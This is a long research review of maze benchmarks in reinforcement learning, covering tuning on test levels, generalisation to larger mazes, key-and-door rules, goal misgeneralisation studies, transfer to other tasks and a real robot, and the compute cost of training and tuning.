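Researchers must choose many settings in reinforcement learning, and they usually try several combinations and keep the best. The safe way is to compare combinations on one set of levels, the validation set, and report results on another. In maze research the two sets often overlap.

Yuan and colleagues tried six sizes for the store of levels, five replay probabilities and seven values of β, which controls how strongly replay favours the top-ranked levels. A full search would cover 210 combinations. They chose the values by performance on the same twelve levels they used for their main results.

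Jiang and colleagues tuned minimax on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and StandardMaze, running each combination five times. Earlier papers had used the same three mazes for validation. These mazes are in the standard test suite, so they probably count towards the averages that minimax reports for the full benchmark. The other four drawings in the twelve-level suite are closely related to these three, and each of the eight levels in Mead and colleagues' suite belongs to one of the same three families.

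Later papers can reuse this tuning without doing any of their own. Coward and colleagues chose settings similar to those in minimax, and Yuan and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier work.

The test mazes are therefore "unseen" only in the sense that the agent's network never trained on them. The researchers had already used scores on those mazes to choose among 210 combinations. That choice can't teach an agent the layout of a maze, so it is much less serious than training on the test mazes, but it can make a method look better than it is.

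If all 210 combinations were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.08 too high on average, purely by luck. Running the winner again with new seeds would remove this error. The chosen settings may also happen to suit these particular twelve mazes, which only testing on new mazes can reveal.

An error of 0.08 would be more than half of PACE's lead over PLR. PLR and ACCEL have the same three settings, so they could benefit from an equally thorough search. Domain randomisation has no store of levels, so it has none of these settings, and part of any method's lead over it could come from tuning.

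Researchers could easily fix this by tuning on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and StandardMaze, then leaving those three and related levels out of the reported average. This would leave five of the suite's twelve levels: the two corridors, FourRooms, SimpleCrossing and PerfectMaze. PACE would still lead on those five, averaging 0.75 against 0.65 for PLR and 0.57 for random mazes, although these levels also influenced PACE's settings.

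### Average levels and worst levels

A method's rank can depend on the kind of test. In the MiniGrid experiments of Rutherford and colleagues, Sampling for Learnability (SFL) had a clear advantage on each agent's worst random mazes but not on the hand-drawn ones. All the methods had the same number of PPO updates, though SFL also used many extra steps to choose its levels.

Mead and colleagues' results agree with this on the drawn mazes. SFL averaged 0.88, close to the two usual versions of ACCEL (0.86 and 0.87) and below DEGen and both methods that used MNA.

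SFL's strength on the worst random mazes makes sense, because SFL gives the agent extra practice on random mazes it solves only sometimes, and this test also targets mazes the agent struggles with. The random generator almost never produces spirals, so SFL's agents get little practice on them.

The evidence that DEGen and PACE do better comes so far from designed mazes and average scores. Neither has a published score on the worst-case test, so they could still fail badly more often than SFL on random mazes.

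## What does a high score show about generalisation?

The standard test mazes have new walls, but nearly everything else stays the same. The agent still looks for one green square, with the same moves and the same small view, usually in a grid of the same size. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can cope with new layouts. Whether it shows anything more depends on how agents do when something other than the walls changes.

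### What can change between training and testing

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort benchmarks by which part of the environment varies: the starting state, the dynamics (how actions change the state), the observations or the reward. A new maze layout counts as a new starting state in this scheme, because the map is part of the state. For mazes, it helps to treat size separately and to add the case where the whole task is different.

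| What changes | Example | Do trained agents face it without more training? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A spiral, after training on scattered walls | Yes, in the standard suite |
| Size | A 51-by-51 maze, after training on 15 by 15 | Yes |
| Rules | A locked door that needs a key | No, researchers train new agents |
| Goal | A choice of two objects, after training with one | Yes, but in a different kind of maze |
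| Senses | A real laser scanner, after a simulated one | Yes, in a few robot trials |
| Whole domain | A survival game or a walking robot | No, researchers train new agents |

The last column matters because the two kinds of test measure different things. If researchers test a trained agent in the new mazes without further training, the score measures what that agent learned. If they train a new agent for the new task, the score measures whether the training method's way of choosing levels still helps. A method could work well in ten domains even if each agent it produced were useless outside the domain it was trained in.

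A high score shows most clearly that an agent can generalise to new layouts, since agents trained on scattered walls now solve most of the hand-designed rooms, spirals and branching mazes. It gives the least evidence about whether the agent could cope with a different view of the maze, because the standard test suite keeps the view the same as in training.

### Much larger mazes

Researchers usually test generalisation to larger mazes on PerfectMaze at 51 by 51 tiles, which has nearly twelve times the area of a training maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL's agents solved 53% of these mazes and Robust PLR's agents solved 25%, while the other methods failed. Five agents per method made 100 attempts each, with a limit of more than 5,000 steps per attempt.

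Cho and colleagues got much lower scores on the same kind of maze. Their own method, TRACED, solved 27%, and their new run of ACCEL solved 20% after twice as many updates. The standard errors are 7 and 8 percentage points, so the two methods may be equally good. Agents trained on random mazes solved only 2%. Cho and colleagues trained on 16 mazes at once instead of 32, which halves the experience in each update and may be one reason ACCEL did so much worse than before. In mazes of about 100 by 100 tiles, no method they tested solved more than 14%.

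PACE has the highest score. Yuan and colleagues report that its agents solved 72.3% of the 51-by-51 mazes within 3,000 steps, averaged over ten agents. So agents can solve mazes far larger than those they trained on, but their success rate depends heavily on the training.

### Does following a wall count?

Parker-Holder and colleagues report that the successful ACCEL agents approximately followed the left-hand rule. Keeping to the left wall solves a perfect maze of any size, which would explain why training on small mazes can be enough.

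The rule also needs very little memory. The agent can see the square to its left, so it can turn left whenever that square is open. It then has to remember that it has just turned. Otherwise, since the corridor it came from is now open on its left, it would turn again and walk back. It needs no record of the dead ends it has visited, although mazes became popular partly as a test of memory.

Following a wall should still count as generalisation, because nobody programmed the rule and an agent that had memorised routes through training mazes would fail in a maze of this size. But the skill is narrower than solving mazes in general. If the agent follows a wall that isn't joined to the rest of the maze, it will circle that wall for ever and miss any goal it can't see from there. A perfect maze has no detached walls, so the test can't expose this weakness.

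Two experiments would show how much more the agents have learned than wall following. One is to remove some walls from the large mazes, so that they contain loops, and see whether the solved rate falls. Removing walls makes a maze easier for an agent that keeps track of where it has been, but can trap one that only follows walls. The other is to run a hand-written wall follower through the whole test suite. The large-maze results for ACCEL, TRACED and PACE compare them only with other trained agents, so they don't show how well wall following alone would do.

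A language model solving a maze from a picture can write the walls out as a text grid and then search it methodically, listing the squares it can reach in one move, then in two, and so on. A correct route then shows that the model can read the picture and search through text, but not that it can plan a route visually. Solved rate alone would therefore be a misleading way to compare the model with a reinforcement learning agent, which also has to explore a maze it can't see.

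### Time limits may explain an odd result

PACE's agents solved 72% of the 51-by-51 mazes but only 36% of the 21-by-21 ones, which are much closer in size to their training mazes. Larger mazes are unlikely to be easier, so the step limit probably explains the difference. Agents had 3,000 steps in the larger mazes and only 250 in the smaller ones.

Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but a rough calculation supports it. A full tour of every passage takes 396 moves in the smaller maze and 2,496 in the large one, which has 625 cells and 624 passages. Over a full tour, a wall follower also makes two turns at each dead end, bend or T-junction, and none where the corridor runs straight. If three cells in four need two turns, the tours take about 550 and 3,430 steps in total.

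The limit of 250 steps therefore covers about 46% of a full tour of the smaller maze, and 3,000 steps cover about 87% of a tour of the large one. If the goal is equally likely to be anywhere, a flawless wall follower would solve roughly half of the smaller mazes and nine-tenths of the large ones. PACE's scores of 36% and 72% are both about three-quarters of those rates, so its agents may be equally good at both sizes. Testing the same agents with 600 steps in the smaller maze would show whether they are, and would take little compute.

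Agents can fail in large mazes even when they have enough time. TRACED's agents solved 64% of the 21-by-21 mazes and 27% of the 51-by-51 ones, where the time limit allowed a complete tour. Small mistakes may be the cause, because they add up over a long search. An agent with a 95% chance of getting through any 100 steps without becoming stuck has a 60% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and a 36% chance of getting through 2,000. A large maze therefore tests an agent's reliability as well as its search method.

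The agents may also have seen different amounts of the maze at once. Parker-Holder and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both describe an observation of 147 numbers, which fits a view of 7 by 7 tiles rather than the usual 5 by 5. An agent with a wider view sees more side passages. The three papers' scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking ACCEL, TRACED and PACE.

### A key and a locked door

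A new rule can be much harder to learn than a new layout. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the maze. The agent picks up the key by walking onto its square, then must face the door and choose an extra action, "use", to open it. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for picking up the key or opening the door.

The new agents were trained on random levels that contained a key and a door, so this was not a zero-shot test of an unfamiliar rule. Such a test would be impossible with the usual maze agent, which has no action for opening doors. But the training levels rarely taught the rule, because in most of them the agent could walk round the door to the goal. In all eight test levels it had to open the door.

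The table gives average solved rates. The last two columns are for agents that trained on larger key mazes and then took the same test.

| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Key mazes, trained on 17 by 17 | Key mazes, trained on 21 by 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 0.76 | 0.52 | not run | not run |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | not run | not run |
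| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | not run | not run |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | not run | not run |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | not run | not run |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

PLR with MaxMC did better than training on random mazes on the ordinary test and far worse on the key test. Part of this reversal could come from the test levels, because Mead and colleagues replaced the spirals, where the key would always lie on the agent's way, with four-room levels. But the reversal also occurs on the five layouts that appear in both tests, where the score fell from 0.95 to 0.44 for random mazes and from 0.96 to 0.27 for PLR with MaxMC.

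Replay probably made practice with the key even rarer, because PVL and MaxMC tend to favour levels the agent already solves. Early in training, those are mostly levels where it can ignore the door. Under random training, levels where it can't ignore the door keep appearing at a steady rate. MNA seems to find the useful levels much more often. With PLR, switching from MaxMC to MNA raised the score on key mazes from 0.29 to 0.84, a far bigger gain than on ordinary mazes.

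On larger training grids, even PLR and ACCEL with MNA did badly. Mead and colleagues explain that random generation becomes less likely to produce a level in which the door matters as the grid grows. DEGen, which builds its levels deliberately, still scored 0.80. However, the agents on larger grids had half as many updates and a lower learning rate, so grid size may not explain the whole fall.

These results limit what a high score on ordinary mazes can show about a training method. Agents trained using PLR with PVL and agents trained on random mazes scored almost the same on ordinary mazes (0.75 and 0.76), but one group almost never opened a door while the other succeeded half the time.

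### Good navigation, wrong goal

An agent can also navigate a maze well but go to the wrong place. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave two early examples from mazes. They trained an agent to steer a mouse to cheese in Procgen's maze game, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often ran to the corner anyway. In the second example, they trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents tended to go for the gem, so they had apparently learned to seek the colour.

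Neither mistake lowers the agent's reward in training, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. Adding a few unusual levels may not fix this. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training level out of 100, and reaching it earns about 0.9. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.009 of its average reward, a difference that the noise of training can easily hide. But its regret on the unusual level is 0.9, so a method that favours levels with high regret should keep returning to that level until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

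*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument by proving that an agent can come close to the highest average return and still misgeneralise, whereas an agent that comes close to the minimax-regret standard cannot. In the paper's grid-world experiments, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not find a minimax-regret policy in every case. These results support regret-based methods better than a small lead on the standard mazes does. The generator must still produce some levels where the two goals require different behaviour, because if the cheese is in the corner of every possible level, an agent that always runs to the corner has no regret.

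In the largest maze study of this problem, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents further with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tried 276 pairs, with 100 attempts per pair, and included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

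The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although training had not taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. The prediction was right about 90% of the time for pairs they had not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the example of the yellow gem, so the feature an agent relies on may depend on the particular objects and network.

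Agents also went on valuing features of their first goal after training on a second one. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important, and the second goal's new feature counted for less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target.

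To simplify, suppose every feature learns at the same speed. All values start at 0 and the target is 4, which corresponds to a 98% chance of reaching the object before time runs out.

1. The agent trains on a red cross. Red and cross rise to 2 each, which makes 4.
2. The agent then trains on a black cross. This is already worth 2 because of its shape, so only 2 more are needed. They are split equally, which takes cross to 3 and black to 1.
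3. Offered a red ring and a black ring, the agent prefers the red one, by 2 to 1, although its latest goal was black. In the model, a difference of 1 means that it chooses red about 73% of the time.

If the agent had trained only on the black cross, black would be worth 2 and red nothing. The full model lets features differ in how fast they gain value and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents. After fitting these to agents trained in one stage, Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect.

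The study is a limited guide to the standard benchmark because its agents see a picture of the whole maze, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. But it shows that the standard solved rate doesn't measure what an agent has learned to seek. In the standard mazes, the green square is the only object apart from walls, so an agent that seeks green things, one that seeks squares and one that heads for anything that isn't a wall would all get the same score. Adding a second object to the test mazes would be an easy way to tell these agents apart, and MiniGrid already has several kinds of object.

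### Do the training methods work on other tasks?

Most papers on choosing training levels include at least one task besides mazes. The table compares random levels with PLR and ACCEL on five tasks. Each row comes from a single paper, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Task | Measure | Random levels | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes | Solved rate | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
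| Mazes with a key and door | Solved rate | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Sokoban | Solved rate | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Walking on rough ground | Average return | −1.6 | −1.9 | 62.7 |
| Craftax | Average reward | 27.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The first three rows are from Mead and colleagues, who used MaxMC as the score for both replay methods. In the walking task, from Cho and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot trained with Robust PLR crosses ground with pits, stumps and stairs. Craftax, from Yuan and colleagues, is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies on several floors.

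ACCEL comes first in four rows and last in the fifth, possibly because it depends on small edits that make a level slightly harder. In Sokoban, an edit can add one more box and a place to put it, and Mead and colleagues think this is why ACCEL does so well there. In Craftax, ACCEL slightly changes the random noise that shapes the landscape, and these changes may do little to control the game's difficulty.

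Other rankings change too. Agents trained with SFL solved 88% of the ordinary mazes but only 2% of the Sokoban levels, where SFL can't use any level the agent has never solved. MNA was better than MaxMC in both kinds of maze, but in Sokoban it was worse with both PLR and ACCEL.

ACCEL's success at walking was also much lower on a kind of obstacle missing from training. In one experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues left stairs out of the training terrain and then tested agents on them. ACCEL's agents crossed the stairs in 12% of attempts and PLR's in 2%. On terrain they had met in training, ACCEL's agents passed 73% of the tests on rough ground and 61% of those with pits.

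The text and tables of Yuan and colleagues' paper report different results for Craftax. In the text, Robust PLR is the strongest of the older methods, with an interquartile mean of 0.618, and PACE scores 0.694. In the tables, Robust PLR scores 0.409, random levels 0.603 and PACE 0.750. The tables are probably more reliable, because they are consistent with each other. Their level-by-level scores put random levels ahead of PLR on 17 of the 20 test levels and ahead of ACCEL on all 20. PACE comes first in both versions, and in the tables it beats random levels on 18 of the 20.

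Training on random levels may have had an advantage in Craftax, because Yuan and colleagues generated the 20 test levels at random, unlike most of the standard maze suite. An agent trained on random levels therefore practises on levels much like those in the test. Choosing the training levels is less useful in that case, and can do harm by making them less like the test levels.

Random levels have also done well in other tasks. Replay methods did not beat them in Kinetix, a large collection of two-dimensional physics tasks that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in 2024, or in the multi-robot version of JaxNav that Rutherford and colleagues used. Choosing levels can still help in those tasks. In multi-robot JaxNav, SFL did better than the replay methods. Cho and colleagues found that TRACED beat Robust PLR there and roughly matched SFL, but their comparison used only three seeds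 and about a fifth of the original training.

If a method outscores others on the standard mazes, that is a reason to try it on another task, but a poor basis for predicting that it will outscore them there too.

### Several kinds of map, and a real robot

*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of transfer between kinds of layout. It uses a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner and four map generators. One generator scatters obstacles in open space, one builds mazes, one joins random points with corridors, and one fits tiles together into warehouses, caves and other layouts. The study trained a separate policy on each generator and a fifth on all four, then tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. Unlike the maze agent, the robot always knows the direction and distance to its goal.

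Transfer between map types depended strongly on which type the policy trained on. The policy that trained on scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of those maps but only 3.3% of the mazes, where it usually drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. The policy that trained on mazes succeeded on 75% of mazes and 85% of the scattered-obstacle maps, but only 42% of the tile maps. It had learned to move fast along corridors, and in open space it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. Training on mazes alone therefore prepares a policy poorly even for some maps that look easier.

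The policy trained on all four kinds of map averaged 91.5%. It had the same total practice as the other policies, so only about a quarter of its practice was in mazes, yet it solved 77% of them, slightly more than the policy trained only on mazes. This is encouraging, but the policy had trained on every kind of map in the test, so its score is not evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar kind. A fairer test of transfer would train on three of the generators and test on the fourth.

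Jestel and colleagues got a large improvement just by drawing random maps from several generators, without scoring levels to choose between them. This also suggests a stronger baseline for maze research than scattering walls with a single generator. A MiniGrid agent trained on a mixture of scattered walls, rooms and perfect mazes might do very well on the standard suite. But many of the test mazes would then no longer be out of distribution, so what a score means depends heavily on the training generator.

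Memory and planning made the most difference in mazes. In a second experiment, the basic policy solved 70% of the mazes, and a version with a recurrent network solved 81%. The basic policy solved 99% when it was given directions along a route from a conventional path planner, which has the map. A simple hand-written controller that followed the planner's route at a safe speed solved 97%. The controller failed almost every maze at twice that speed, while the trained policies had learned to slow down before tight passages.

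Jestel and colleagues then ran their policies on a real robot without further training. The policy trained on all four generators reached its goal in a cluttered room, steering round tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had been in the simulator. In a maze-like layout, the same policy drove into a dead end, came out, drove into it again and never reached the goal. The recurrent policy entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then went straight to the goal. These individual demonstrations don't give a success rate, but they show that a skill learned on generated maps can transfer from simulated to real sensors, and that memory can help in a real maze too.

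## How much computation does one result take?

Training one agent on the standard maze benchmark usually takes about 246 million environment steps. With dcd, the usual software until 2023, a run of about this length took 2.5 to 18 days on one graphics processor, depending on the training method. A published comparison needs dozens of runs.

### Why a small maze needs so much experience

The agent learns almost nothing from much of its early experience, because most attempts run to the 250-step limit and earn zero. At this stage, one PPO round of 256 steps in each of 32 mazes holds little more than 32 attempts, and only the few that reach the goal by chance contain any reward. Even a success is hard to learn from, because a single reward at the end doesn't show which of perhaps a hundred turns and moves helped.

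Learning what to remember also takes experience. The network has to learn to record dead ends and to act on that record together, since neither helps without the other. Memory also adds computing time, because an LSTM has to process an episode one step at a time. To save time, Jiang and colleagues removed the LSTM from most of their level designers in 2021. They kept it only for PAIRED with at most 25 walls, where the designer struggled to learn without it.

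The variety of layouts increases the computation needed. An update based on 32 mazes may improve the agent's performance in those 32 and worsen it in others, and such errors take many updates to average out. In their tests of minimax, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of mazes per update from 32 to 2,048 and recorded how much training the agents needed to reach a given solved rate. With larger batches, the agents generally needed fewer updates but more steps in total.

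Agents keep improving for a long time. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports testing one ACCEL agent at several points in its training, on levels from its own store. After 5,000 updates, which take about 90 million steps, the agent could reliably solve only levels with few walls and a short path to the goal. After 20,000 updates, it could solve almost all the levels tested.

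Robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL also use steps to score levels, and the agent does not learn from these steps. SFL uses the most. At the rate in Rutherford and colleagues' maze experiments, SFL would need another 1.9 billion steps to choose levels for an agent that learned from 246 million.

### The usual budget

The common figure comes from three settings that most papers share:

30,000 updates × 256 steps × 32 parallel mazes = 245,760,000 steps.

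This is enough for about a million attempts if they all run to the step limit, or about ten million if each takes 25 steps. Coward et al. and Yuan et al. both use the same budget, though other papers have used more.

| Where the budget comes from | Method | Updates from which the agent learns | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxUED, 2024 | Random mazes | 30,000 | 246 million |
| Robust PLR paper, 2021 | Robust PLR | about 15,000 | 250 million |
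| Robust PLR paper, longer run | Robust PLR | about 30,000 | 500 million |
| ACCEL paper, 2022 | Robust PLR | 20,000 | 327 million |
| ACCEL paper, 2022 | ACCEL | 20,000 | 369 million |
| PAIRED paper, 2020 | PAIRED | not given | 3 billion |

Jiang and colleagues (2021) give a figure of 3 × 10^9 steps for PAIRED. This is twelve times the usual budget, and three times the upper end of the 10^8 to 10^9 steps that the minimax report gives for reproducing a typical result.

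*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* rounds its budget to 350 million steps, but ACCEL's settings give a total of about 368.6 million. ACCEL replays a stored level 80% of the time and draws a new one 20% of the time, so 20,000 rounds of replay come with about 5,000 rounds of new levels. Each replay round also leads to a round in which the agent plays edited copies, which brings the total to about 45,000 rounds of 8,192 steps each. The agent learns from fewer than half of these steps.

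The amount of training can determine whether a comparison finds any difference between methods. With up to 50 walls and 500 million steps, Jiang and colleagues found that agents trained on random mazes or with any of the replay methods solved most of the test mazes nearly every time. They considered this setting too easy to separate the methods, so they based their main results on mazes with at most 25 walls. Coward and colleagues were surprised in 2024 by how well random mazes did, but the appendix of the paper that introduced Robust PLR had already reported a similar result.

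### Equal updates or equal steps?

A fair comparison gives every method the same amount of training, but researchers disagree about what to count. The table shows how much training each method gets under two counting rules. It assumes 256 steps in 32 mazes per round and uses the replay rates from Coward and colleagues (50% for PLR and 80% for ACCEL). The figures include the steps of both of PAIRED's students.

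| Method | Steps needed for 30,000 updates | Updates possible with 246 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 246 million | 30,000 |
| PLR | 246 million | 30,000 |
| Robust PLR | 492 million | 15,000 |
| PAIRED | 492 million | 15,000 |
| ACCEL | 553 million | 13,300 |

ACCEL takes more than twice as many environment steps per update as training on random mazes does, so a paper that compares them can match the number of updates or the number of steps, but not both.

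Robust PLR's lead over ordinary PLR can depend on whether the two methods are compared at equal steps or equal updates. In the 2021 experiments with 25 walls, PLR trained for 250 million steps and had an average reward of 0.5 on the test mazes. Robust PLR had 0.6 after the same number of steps and 0.7 after the same number of updates, which took 500 million steps. The averages have standard errors of about 0.1, so even the larger lead of 0.2 is not certain from these figures alone, but Jiang and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement over PLR at equal updates.

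Older software also left some steps out of the count. According to Coward and colleagues, it counted the main student's steps in PAIRED but not the antagonist's. For ACCEL, it counted a round of replay and the round of edited copies that followed as one update cycle. JaxUED counts all of these, but not the moves of PAIRED's designer. The designer makes 60 moves for each of 32 mazes, which would add 1,920 steps to the 16,384 that the two students take in a round, or about 12%.

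Even recent papers can be unclear about how many updates an agent received. Yuan and colleagues list 30,000 updates and 245 million steps for all five of their methods. But 245 million steps is only enough for 30,000 rounds of play, and Robust PLR, ACCEL and PACE all use some rounds only to score levels, so 30,000 is probably the number of rounds. PACE replays stored levels in 70% of its rounds, so its agent would have learned from about 21,000 of them. The agent trained on random mazes, the weakest of the other methods, would have learned from all 30,000, so PACE probably reached its higher scores with fewer updates.

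Matching updates makes sense if simulation takes almost no computation and the question is which levels the agent learns most from. If experience is hard to collect, as it would be on a real robot, matching steps makes more sense. But matching steps counts a scoring step the same as a learning step, although scoring skips the passes in which PPO adjusts the network. A paper that reports both counts, including every step used for scoring, lets readers apply the rule that suits their purpose.

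Update counts are also comparable only when batches are the same size. With 2,048 parallel mazes, 30,000 updates take 15.7 billion steps, 64 times the usual number.

### Run times on the older software

Hours on a graphics processor (GPU) measure all the computation, including scoring, learning and the work of any designer. In the minimax report, Jiang and colleagues give the time dcd took for 30,000 updates on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, averaged over ten runs. The other two columns give totals, calculated from these times, for the ten seeds that many papers use.

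| Method | Hours per seed | Hours for ten seeds | Days on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 63 | 630 | 26 |
| Robust PLR | 119 | 1,190 | 50 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 1,040 | 43 |
| PAIRED | 426 | 4,260 | 178 |
| All four | 712 | 7,120 | 297 |

A comparison of four methods therefore took 7,120 GPU-hours, or about 297 days on one GPU. The 40 runs are independent, so they can run in parallel, but even with 40 GPUs, PAIRED would take almost 18 days to finish.

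PAIRED accounts for 60% of the total. Its two students together take twice as many steps as one agent on random mazes, but its runs took nearly seven times as long. This may be partly because dcd ran the two students one after the other, since Jiang and colleagues credit minimax's speed partly to running them in parallel. The designer also has to build each maze before the students can enter it, and its own network must be trained.

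When Coward and colleagues compare dcd with their own library, they halve PAIRED's time to 213 hours because it ran for twice as many steps in dcd. They do not adjust the times for Robust PLR and ACCEL, although these methods also run for about twice as many steps when updates are matched. If every method were cut to 246 million steps, the total for all four would fall from 712 hours per seed to somewhat under 400.

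Hours are a less consistent measure of computation than steps, even on the same model of GPU. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues reported that 250 million steps took about 40 hours with random mazes and 160 with PAIRED, compared with the later figures of 63 and 426. The later runs probably allowed more walls, which would give PAIRED's designer more moves, but that wouldn't explain why the runs on random mazes were also slower.

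### Why the GPU spends so long waiting

In dcd, the mazes run on ordinary processors (CPUs) while the neural network runs on the GPU. Every step requires an exchange between them:

1. The CPU sends the GPU what the agents in the 32 mazes can see.
2. The network on the GPU chooses 32 actions.
3. The CPU carries out the actions and works out the next 32 views.

After 256 of these exchanges, the mazes pause while the GPU adjusts the network. A full run has 7.68 million exchanges, and each must finish before the next can start. A GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, so a batch of 32 tiny views leaves most of it idle.

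The 30,000 rounds took 63 hours, or about 7.6 seconds each. Jiang and colleagues report that MiniGrid can simulate 32 mazes at a total of about 12,000 steps a second. At that speed, simulating movement in the mazes should have taken only roughly 0.7 seconds of each round.

Adjusting the network probably took little time too. Robust PLR needs about 30,000 extra rounds without learning, and these added 56 hours, or 6.7 seconds per round. A round without learning was therefore only about a second shorter than one with it. This suggests that most of each round was spent on the exchanges and other overhead, but the estimate is loose, because ACCEL took less time than Robust PLR even though it should have played more rounds.

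Running more mazes at once on the CPU would have helped only a little. MiniGrid's speed rises from 12,000 steps a second with 32 mazes to 16,000 with 256, and is still 16,000 with 1,024. Newer software runs the mazes on the GPU as well, which avoids the exchanges with the CPU and cuts a run from days to hours.

Some researchers still face long training times. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training for only 20,000 updates on a V100 took about 50 hours per seed with random mazes and 100 with PLR and ACCEL.

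### What a whole paper costs

The 2021 paper on Robust PLR is unusual in giving a total. Its main maze results took roughly 18,300 hours on V100s, or about 763 days on a single one. The total can be rebuilt from the paper's times for 250 million steps:

- Random mazes took 40 hours.
- A designer that simply tries to make the agent fail took 50.
- PLR and Robust PLR took 100 each.
- PAIRED and REPAIRED took 160 each.

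Running all six methods takes 610 hours for one seed and 6,100 for ten. The experiments with 50 walls ran for twice as many steps, which adds 12,200 hours, for a total of exactly 18,300. That total seems to leave out the longer run of Robust PLR with 25 walls, which would add about 1,000 hours.

These computing requirements affect which experiments researchers run. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* uses five seeds per method in its maze experiments instead of ten, and takes its PAIRED scores from the 2021 paper instead of retraining PAIRED. For those scores, PAIRED trained for about 30,000 updates, while ACCEL trained for 20,000. The paper also leaves out methods that train a whole population of agents, because they require so much computation.

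### The cost of tuning

Papers rarely include the search for good settings in their totals, though it can take more computation than the final runs. If each of the 210 combinations in Yuan and colleagues' grid of replay settings gets one full run, the search takes 51.6 billion steps, 21 times as many as the ten final runs of PACE. At dcd's speed on random mazes, that would take one V100 about 551 days, or seven and a half years with five seeds per combination. Yuan and colleagues used JaxUED, which is far faster, and a grid this large would hardly be practical without such software.

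Testing each combination of settings only once saves computation but makes the choice unreliable, because results vary so much between seeds on this benchmark. For minimax, Jiang and colleagues trained five agents for every combination they inspected, each for 30,000 updates. The values they listed for Robust PLR allow 15,552 combinations, which would take 77,760 runs, so they searched only parts of the grid. Changing one setting at a time would still require 100 runs, five for each of 20 combinations. On dcd, those 100 runs would have taken 11,900 hours, ten times as long as the final ten runs of the method.

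The search for the 2021 paper was smaller. Jiang and colleagues list 24 combinations of replay settings for PLR and used three seeds. If they ran every combination for 250 million steps, the search added about 7,200 hours to the 18,300. ACCEL's search in the mazes covered four combinations, because ACCEL took most of its settings from earlier papers.

Shorter trial runs also save computation. For a car-racing task in the same 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues tuned PPO on random tracks in runs of 300 updates instead of the full 2,500 or so, then used the chosen settings for every method. This is riskier in mazes, where rewards are rare at first and the settings that produce the fastest early learning may not be the best after 30,000 updates.

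## How far have faster simulators lowered the cost?

On the same hardware, software that runs the mazes on the GPU trains agents 20 to 30 times faster than dcd with most methods, and about 60 times faster with PAIRED. Researchers have used part of this speedup to shorten their experiments and the rest to train agents for longer.

### Mazes as arrays

MiniGrid runs on the CPU and starts a separate Python process for each extra copy of a maze, as Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024) explain in *NAVIX*, a report on a faster version of the library. The newer programs store mazes as arrays of numbers instead. One array marks every square of every maze as wall or empty, and others hold the agents' positions and directions. To move 1,024 agents forward in 1,024 mazes, the program

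1. adds each agent's direction to its position, which gives 1,024 target squares,
2. looks up which of those squares are walls,
3. keeps the old position where there is a wall and uses the new one everywhere else.

Each of these is a single operation on a whole array, which is the kind of work a GPU does best.

The programs are written in JAX, a Python library that compiles code for GPUs and similar chips. A researcher writes the rules for one maze, and JAX turns them into a version that runs thousands at once. The same compiled program can also contain the agent's network, the PPO update and the store of levels. Observations and actions then stay on the GPU throughout training, which removes the millions of exchanges with the CPU that slowed dcd.

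Code for JAX has to follow stricter rules than ordinary Python, especially for loops and "if" statements. All the mazes in a batch also advance together, so when one ends, the program immediately puts its agent in a new maze or back at the start of the same one. Finding the shortest path also took some thought. For minimax, Jiang and colleagues used matrix multiplication to find the distances between all pairs of squares at once.

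They measured the speed of their maze against MiniGrid's, without any training:

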